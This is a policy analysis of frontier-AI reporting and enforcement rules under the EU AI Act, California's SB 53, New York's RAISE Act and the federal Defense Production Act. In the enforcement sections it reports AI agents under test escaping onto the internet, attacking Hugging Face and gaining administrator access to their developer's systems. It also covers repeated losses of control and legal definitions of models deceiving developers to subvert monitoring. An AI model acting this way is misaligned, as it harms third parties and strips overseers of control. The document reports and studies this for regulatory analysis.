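A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. Under the last part of Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This could be more work for the company than signing. The Commission could also learn less if the company waits for questions.

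Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the Digital Omnibus, states in its recitals that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, under which the authorities would treat a company as compliant unless they could show otherwise. Under the Act, companies will get that presumption only by following harmonised European standards, and only for the duties those standards cover. The amending regulation removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a type of binding secondary legislation. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission must now publish its assessment.

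### American companies and their data centres

The Act can apply to hyperscalers' models even though most hyperscalers are American and many of their data centres are outside the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules cover companies established outside the EU if they place models on the EU market, whether through a download, a cloud service, an application or an API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model).

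A provider established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells note in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Article 54 requires the provider to do this before it places the model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU even if the model was trained elsewhere. However, the representative is not an independent source of information, because it works from documents that the provider supplies.

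Articles 51 to 55 place all of these duties on the provider, whoever owns the hardware.

Ownership does affect how a developer meets the cybersecurity duty, because that duty covers physical infrastructure. A hyperscaler can secure its own buildings, vet its own technicians and control its own network. A laboratory that rents compute has to obtain the same protection through its contract with the cloud company, and it remains responsible to the Commission if that protection proves inadequate. The hyperscaler is therefore probably better placed to comply with this duty.

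### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office spent that year helping companies to comply, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues". Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

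The extra time for older models could cause disputes. When counting compute, the Commission's guidelines treat later updates as part of the same model's life. A provider might therefore argue that a model it released in July 2025 and has improved since is still the old model, so the provider has until 2027 to comply. The argument would be much weaker if the provider had trained a new model from scratch under the same product name. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models qualify for the extra time and document their reasons.

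*Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage applies to any hyperscaler. A company with a turnover of €300 billion could face a fine of up to €9 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Missing the notification deadline could lead to a fine, since the article covers breaches of any relevant provision of the Act. A provider could also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, refusing to carry out measures the Commission has requested, or denying it access to a model it wants to evaluate. A company that should have notified a model in late 2025 and still hasn't is presumably at risk now, although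 the Commission had no power to fine it when the failure began.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The fine must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account commitments that the provider made under a code of practice, which is another reason to sign one. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

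Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" and has no rule on whether the group's turnover counts when the provider is a subsidiary. If a hyperscaler's AI laboratory were a separate company with little revenue, 3% of its turnover could be a tiny fraction of 3% of the group's. Fines under EU competition law often take the whole economic group into account, and the Commission might well try to do the same here.

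### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus amended the Act and postponed its rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. The European Union published it in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. It did not postpone the rules described here or amend Articles 51 to 55, the fines in Article 101 or the dates for general-purpose models.

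Some of its changes still affect hyperscalers. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one made by another company in its group. If one subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot based on it, the AI Office will usually supervise both. Exceptions remain for certain sensitive uses, including some in law enforcement, border control and finance. The regulation also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice" to the normal budget process, so its staff size still depends on later budget decisions.

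The Commission can still change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Unless both indicate earlier that they won't object, a higher threshold adopted today would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. Until then, providers would have to keep notifying the Commission of models that reach the current threshold.

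### Enforcement so far

The steps the Commission announced in August 2026 were mostly preparations. Besides the reporting tools, it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. It did not name any provider as being under investigation.

The European Commission has set out in an implementing regulation how it will evaluate models and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Among other things, the regulation covers how providers give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how long the Commission has to act.

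Formal proceedings may be rare at first. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with the technical compliance dialogues it held during the first year, and expects these to continue and perhaps intensify. It may use its formal powers where a dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns. This is a sensible start for a new regime with unsettled technical standards, and companies may speak more openly when they don't expect a fine. But if the AI Office settles a late notice or a doubtful compute estimate privately, other providers won't learn what it considers acceptable.

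## What do California and New York require of frontier developers?

California and New York rely mainly on published safety policies and incident reports. Unlike the EU, neither state requires a developer to report that it has begun a large training run, though New York will keep a register of the largest developers.

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom set up a working group on governing frontier AI. The group's March 2025 report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the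 companies' claims.

### What every frontier developer owes in California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report must give:

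- the developer's website and a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages and kinds of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Most of the required information would appear in an ordinary product announcement. The developer does not have to say how much compute it used, where it trained the model or who owned the chips. It can include the information in a longer document, such as the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model.

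A frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
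- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control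 of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These definitions leave out some events that most people would call serious. If a foreign government copied the weights of a hyperscaler's most capable model, the company would not have to file an incident report with California unless somebody was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. A company that has signed the European Code of Practice would have to report the same theft to the AI Office within five days.

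SB 53 also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

The last duty protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. It may not retaliate against one who does. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

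The term "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. This limit matters for hyperscalers because when a company trains on its own computers, the people who know about a run include those who allocate the chips and maintain the data centre, and few of them work on safety incidents. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for these employees, but that law protects reports of legal violations. A technician who revealed a very large training run might have no violation to report, because SB 53 does not require the company to disclose the run.

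### What only a large frontier developer owes

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its standing policy for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

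SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard. A company could presumably write in its framework that it seldom uses outside assessors and still comply. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. The framework becomes demanding only if the company makes specific promises in it, because the state can penalise the company for breaking them.

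The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this would let a company relax a safety rule, release a model under the relaxed rule the next day, and publish the new version and its justification as late as 30 days after making the change.

A large developer's transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and any other steps it took under its framework. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and send monthly updates to anyone who raises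 one.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under SB 53. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Hyperscalers are far above the revenue threshold, so this exemption doesn't help them, but a company with annual revenue of $300 billion takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a report that arrives 20 days late is one violation or 20.

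### No notice when training begins

California's duties above apply to a frontier developer from the first day of a large enough training run, but none requires it to announce the run. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a confidential channel for developers, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists two kinds of report they can submit there: critical safety incidents, and periodic summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites.

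Suppose a hyperscaler with an existing framework uses 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model on 100,000 of its own H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a run that starts on 1 January 2027 takes about 145 days and ends in late May. If the company releases the model in September, without any incident or internal-use assessment in the meantime, its transparency report will be the first document about that model that California law requires, and the report need not give the operation count. If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the Commission by mid-January at the latest.

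A company's first frontier model is a partial exception, because a large frontier developer must have a published framework from the start of training. If a company without a framework publishes one, outsiders can guess that a training run has begun or soon will. They get no such clue about later runs, or about the biggest developers, which published frameworks voluntarily years ago.

SB 53's only provisions on supplying compute concern CalCompute, a proposed public cloud for research and innovation. They take effect only if the state funds them.

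### The annual review of definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can suggest a different compute threshold, for example, but only the Legislature can adopt it.

The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and what thresholds other governments use. It must also aim for definitions that "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify. The present compute test is hard for outsiders to verify when a hyperscaler trains on its own hardware, since the company holds all the usage records. Revenue is much easier to check, at least for a listed company, but it doesn't show whether the company has trained a frontier model, so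 the department may have trouble finding a replacement for the compute test.

The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so SB 53 does not require anyone to recommend changes to it. If the definition is too narrow, as the events of July 2026 suggest, the Legislature will have to act without relying on such a recommendation.

Two other annual reports begin at the same time. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will summarise reports from covered employees. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information. Since the original reports are exempt from California's public records law, outsiders may see only these summaries.

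### What New York changes

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of a critical safety incident, but its deadline for reporting one is much shorter than SB 53's. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. If engineers find convincing evidence at noon on Monday, the report is due at noon on Thursday, even if the security team doesn't confirm the incident until Friday. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

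New York gives the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Examples in the law include more information after an incident and copies of companies' frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add duties.

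The New York Attorney General can sue large frontier developers for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, smaller frontier developers face no such penalty. The act rules out private lawsuits over violations and, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section.

New York's wording on frameworks is also slightly stricter. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording might make it harder for a company to comply with only general statements, though no court has yet compared the two phrases.

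| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By deployment | By deployment |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
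| Whistleblower protection | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in the act |
| Published framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes, "in detail" |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | None | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes |
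| Notice of a training run | Nobody | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### New York's disclosure statement

The biggest addition is a filing requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the office and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must contain:

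- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its major owners
- names and details for three contacts who can answer questions from the office or other government bodies.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did so during the previous five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the list includes only those who own 50% or more. A listed hyperscaler with widely held shares may therefore have to name only a parent company, or no one.

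None of the information required in the statement is about a model. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of a frontier model is transferred or the filed information changes materially. A new training run doesn't change any of the required information, so a hyperscaler could train six frontier models in two years, all in its own data centres, and file one statement.

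The act gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous, so the filing requirement does not work as a safety licence. A company that doesn't file, or gives false information, can face a further penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, after notice and a hearing.

The register could still be useful because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders will see whether a particular hyperscaler considers itself a large frontier developer with business in New York. The European Commission's list, when it appears, will name models instead.

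New York might also be able to get notice of training runs without a new law. The office has general rulemaking power, and the act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could try to add planned training runs to the form. A developer might object that lawmakers listed the statement's contents and left training runs out, but the wording is broad enough to make the attempt plausible.

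### Which models New York's law covers

The RAISE Act applies to a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. A model that the public can use there clearly qualifies. A model that engineers in a Manhattan office helped to build presumably qualifies too, even if the chips are in Iowa. A hyperscaler's model could fall outside the act if the company trained it outside New York, with staff based elsewhere, and nobody used it in the state. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, though a court would probably still want some connection with California before applying it.

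The version that New York lawmakers passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its threshold for large developers was $100 million in compute spending rather than a level of revenue. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

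That last provision would have covered some of the smaller models that a hyperscaler derives from its largest ones. Those smaller models can now stay below the threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amending act repealed the whole article and replaced it with text based on SB 53. Universities in New York remain exempt when they do academic research.

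### Enforcement so far

New York cannot enforce its requirements until January. California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months.

In an early public accusation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the model as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident of its compliance and said the relevant language in the framework was ambiguous. Ambiguous promises are harder to enforce, so when a company writes the rules that bind it, its lawyers may reasonably prefer them.

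A much larger case arose from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued in November, as the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced.

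The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, starting at section 17200) prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies act to end a public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public.

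The caption does not cite SB 53, whose main provisions begin at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code. SB 53 could still play a supporting role, since California courts allow a claim of "unlawful" business practice to rest on the violation of another statute. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles conduct that SB 53 forbids. But the two laws in the caption are general. They contain no compute threshold and would apply equally to a hyperscaler, a start-up or a company that had never trained a model.

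The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Yet OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's account is right, even subpoenas produced little about the individual incidents. SB 53 had required OpenAI to report only those that met the law's definition.

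Private groups are using the Unfair Competition Law too. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), on behalf of Public Citizen and three other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so this suit could test a hyperscaler's conduct under general law before any case does under SB 53.

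### Did the July incident count as a critical safety incident?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it gave limited access.

The definition largely supports this conclusion. Its provisions on loss of control and on access to model weights both require death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but apparently nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so neither provision applies.

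The catastrophic-risk provision fits the conduct more closely. Autonomous agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition covers. However, a catastrophic risk must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and "materialized" is most naturally read to mean that harm on that scale has occurred. One could argue that lesser harm is enough if the same conduct might have led to a catastrophe, but this strains the meaning of the word.

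The case for reporting is strongest on the remaining ground, deception. The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the exception may not apply. According to KQED, the company told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

The state would still have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and did so in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Escaping through a technical flaw is not obviously deception. The complaint describes a separate attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own systems. That attack comes closer to subverting a developer's controls, but whether it involved deception is also unclear.

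The models were also experimental, and SB 53 is unclear about models still in training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that a model still in training and below that total is not yet a frontier model. But its definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has only "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests otherwise. A hyperscaler that lost control of a partly trained model would face the same uncertainty.

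New York's shorter deadline would not have changed the outcome, because the state uses the same definition. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, although future ones may not be.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

The July incident is the best example the law's critics have. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. Wiener has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours when a covered model acted autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

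OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about SB 53. In August it called for California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the law. Both that article and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connect the request to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was responsible for the incident and has an obvious interest in looking cooperative, but its request for a stronger law still makes it hard to defend the present definition as strict enough.

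Other critics object to how lawmakers wrote the bill. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says the law lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. The final law relies heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves and on penalties too small to matter much to a hyperscaler.

Ziosi and co-authors defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that AI changes so fast that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. In their view, a law that makes companies produce evidence is useful either way, because it helps legislators write the next one. This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but it is less convincing about incidents, because SB 53 was meant to gather evidence and did not require a report of the most prominent incident of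 its first year. Ziosi and co-authors also want California to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One co-author has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

Opponents of state regulation complain of the opposite problem. A developer must follow SB 53 in California and soon the RAISE Act in New York, with different deadlines, agencies and penalties, and Illinois has adopted a similar framework. Each new state adds lawyers' fees and another chance to miss a deadline. New York also charges large developers for the cost of regulating them. The companies best able to absorb all this are the hyperscalers, so the rules could strengthen their position against smaller rivals. (Whether Washington could replace the state laws with a single federal one is a separate question.)

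The burden looks light for now. California and New York require nearly the same documents, so one framework and one transparency report should usually satisfy both, and a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet the 15-day one. SB 53 prevents California cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and California's Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

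A better objection is that SB 53 can put developers that promise more at a disadvantage. A company that promises extensive outside testing and skips some of it risks a penalty that a company promising very little would avoid. Public criticism may discourage the vaguest frameworks, and New York's requirement for detail may help, but neither law sets a minimum that would remove the advantage of promising less.

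Widening the definition of an incident would also mean more reports for developers to file, and officials might struggle to pick out the important ones. If every loss of control during testing were reportable, OpenAI alone would have owed more than 80 reports. But SB 53 requires only a short form giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A hyperscaler could complete 80 of those without much trouble, and the state would learn about failures inside private data centres that it now hears of mainly when a victim or the company chooses to speak.

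## What has the US federal government required, and could it override the states?

In October 2023, before either state asked for information about large training runs, President Biden ordered companies to report those runs and their largest computing clusters. Officials drafted a rule that would have required quarterly notices. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final, and in December 2025 he signed another order aimed at state AI laws. Congress is now considering three bills that would create new federal duties for the same companies.

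### The 2023 order and the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to demand two kinds of report. Section 4.2(a)(i) covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to. They had to report:

- their training activities and plans
- who owned and held the model's weights
- how they protected the training process and the weights
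- how the model had performed in red-team (adversarial) tests.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

A dual-use foundation model had to be a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping an amateur make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Such a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching these capabilities.

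An executive order directs how officials use their existing powers, so Biden needed a statute that let the government demand information from private companies. He chose the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the legal basis in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Section 705 of the act allows the President to require reports from any person, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The section expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

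BIS used it on 26 January 2024 to issue a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The public could not see the answers because the act prohibits officials from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

Officials running a survey of this kind have to know which companies to ask. They can easily identify a hyperscaler that advertises its models, but a company that has said little about its plans is harder to find.

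### The rule proposed in September 2024

Under the proposed rule, companies would have had to come forward themselves. Either of two activities would have triggered a notice:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, for any kind of AI model
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

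The order itself had set the networking speed at 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised it and asked for comments on the change.

A cluster of roughly 100,000 H100 chips would reach the second trigger at the chip's 16-bit speed. The draft didn't specify a number format, so a company that counted 8-bit operations would reach it with about 50,000 chips. The draft excluded "sparse" speeds, the higher figures that chipmakers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

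Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have had to cover the quarter just ended and anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

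BIS had to ask about the same subjects as the order, from training plans to red-team results, and could ask about others. The last subject on its list was any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. BIS could therefore have learned about dangerous test results months before a company released a model. The European notice doesn't have to include test results, and California and New York ask for a published summary only by the time of release.

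The six-month window would also have given officials early warning. Under the proposed rule, a hyperscaler starting a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre on 1 January 2027 would have owed a notice on 15 July 2026 if it had planned the run by then, and otherwise on 15 October. The European deadline for the same run is mid-January 2027 at the latest, and California sets no deadline.

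But quarterly deadlines would have let a company that moved quickly finish a training run before it had to give notice. If it decided on 20 October to begin a 29-day run on 1 November, its next notice would have been due on 15 January, more than six weeks after training ended.

A hyperscaler that built a large cluster and trained on it would have come under the rule twice, as the company conducting the run and as the company acquiring the cluster. Neither trigger mentions a customer, so the rule would have avoided the wording problem in SB 1047's cluster section. If a laboratory had rented its computers, it would have reported the run and the cloud company would have reported the cluster, but a hyperscaler would have filed both reports itself. BIS would have known the cluster's location and computing power, which is useful for checking a claim about training, but no second company would have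 corroborated the information.

The draft's wording might have exempted older data centres. The order covered anyone who *possessed* a large cluster, while the draft referred to acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the draft would not have required a hyperscaler to give notice of a cluster it had finished years before. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that the agency meant to include companies that had already developed clusters, so a final version would probably have fixed this.

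BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range started at zero because no models then in use, or almost none, had required 10^26 operations. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little work for a hyperscaler.

Under the rule, BIS would only have collected information. The rule set no safety standard and gave BIS no way to delay a training run or release, whatever the answers showed.

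### How federal reporting ended, and whether it could return

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Because the rule was only proposed, no company ever had to file a quarterly notice. The January 2024 survey was the only part of the programme that companies had to answer. Revocation also removed one of the three authorities that BIS had cited for the rule, leaving the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation.

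A president can't repeal a statute, so the act survived. A later administration could send out another survey, probably fairly quickly, because BIS had planned to collect the AI reports under a standing approval for its industry surveys. But section 705 of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and the renewal in force during the 2024 survey ran until 30 September 2025. Any new survey would need a later extension that is still in force when BIS sends it out.

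It would also revive an argument about whether the act covers AI safety. Critics of Biden's order, including Republicans in Congress, saw it as a misuse of the act. They argue that officials may ask whether American companies can make enough of something the military needs, but may not use the same power to supervise a commercial chatbot. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to ensure that industry could meet the country's defence needs. The act defines "national defense" through a list of programmes that includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, and companies train most of their frontier models for other purposes.

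BIS started from the military's own use of AI. Manufacturers already put it into aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, and dual-use foundation models could make all of these more capable. From this BIS drew four reasons for asking questions:

- The government needs to know which companies can supply such models, in case it has to stimulate their development.
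- It needs evidence that the models are reliable, because an error in a weapon could kill people.
- It needs to know whether attackers could disable or manipulate them.
- It has to prepare for adversaries who use similar models, so it needs to see tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

The first three reasons fit the statute well, since a government that buys AI for its armed forces has an interest in the number of suppliers and the security of their products. The fourth fits less well, because by the same logic officials could demand safety data on almost any product that an enemy might misuse. A permanent quarterly duty also looks less like an "industry study" than a single survey does.

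Still, the text of section 705 gives BIS considerable support. It applies to "any person", mentions reports as well as studies, and lets the President decide what is necessary. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That would have weakened BIS's case where section 705 is unclear, though perhaps less than usual, because the statute grants the discretion explicitly. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled. A one-off survey would probably have survived a challenge, and the quarterly rule might have.

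Even on the broadest reading, section 705 only lets the president ask questions, so setting safety standards for frontier models would require another law.

### What Washington requires today

No federal statute now requires a developer to tell the government that it has begun a large training run. For most of 2025 and early 2026, the administration treated the lack of such a requirement as good policy. In a March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Less than three months later, that position already looked dated, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from a professional association for privacy specialists.

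Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces Trump's move towards federal oversight to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. At first this oversight was voluntary, under a presidential order that set up federal reviews of frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

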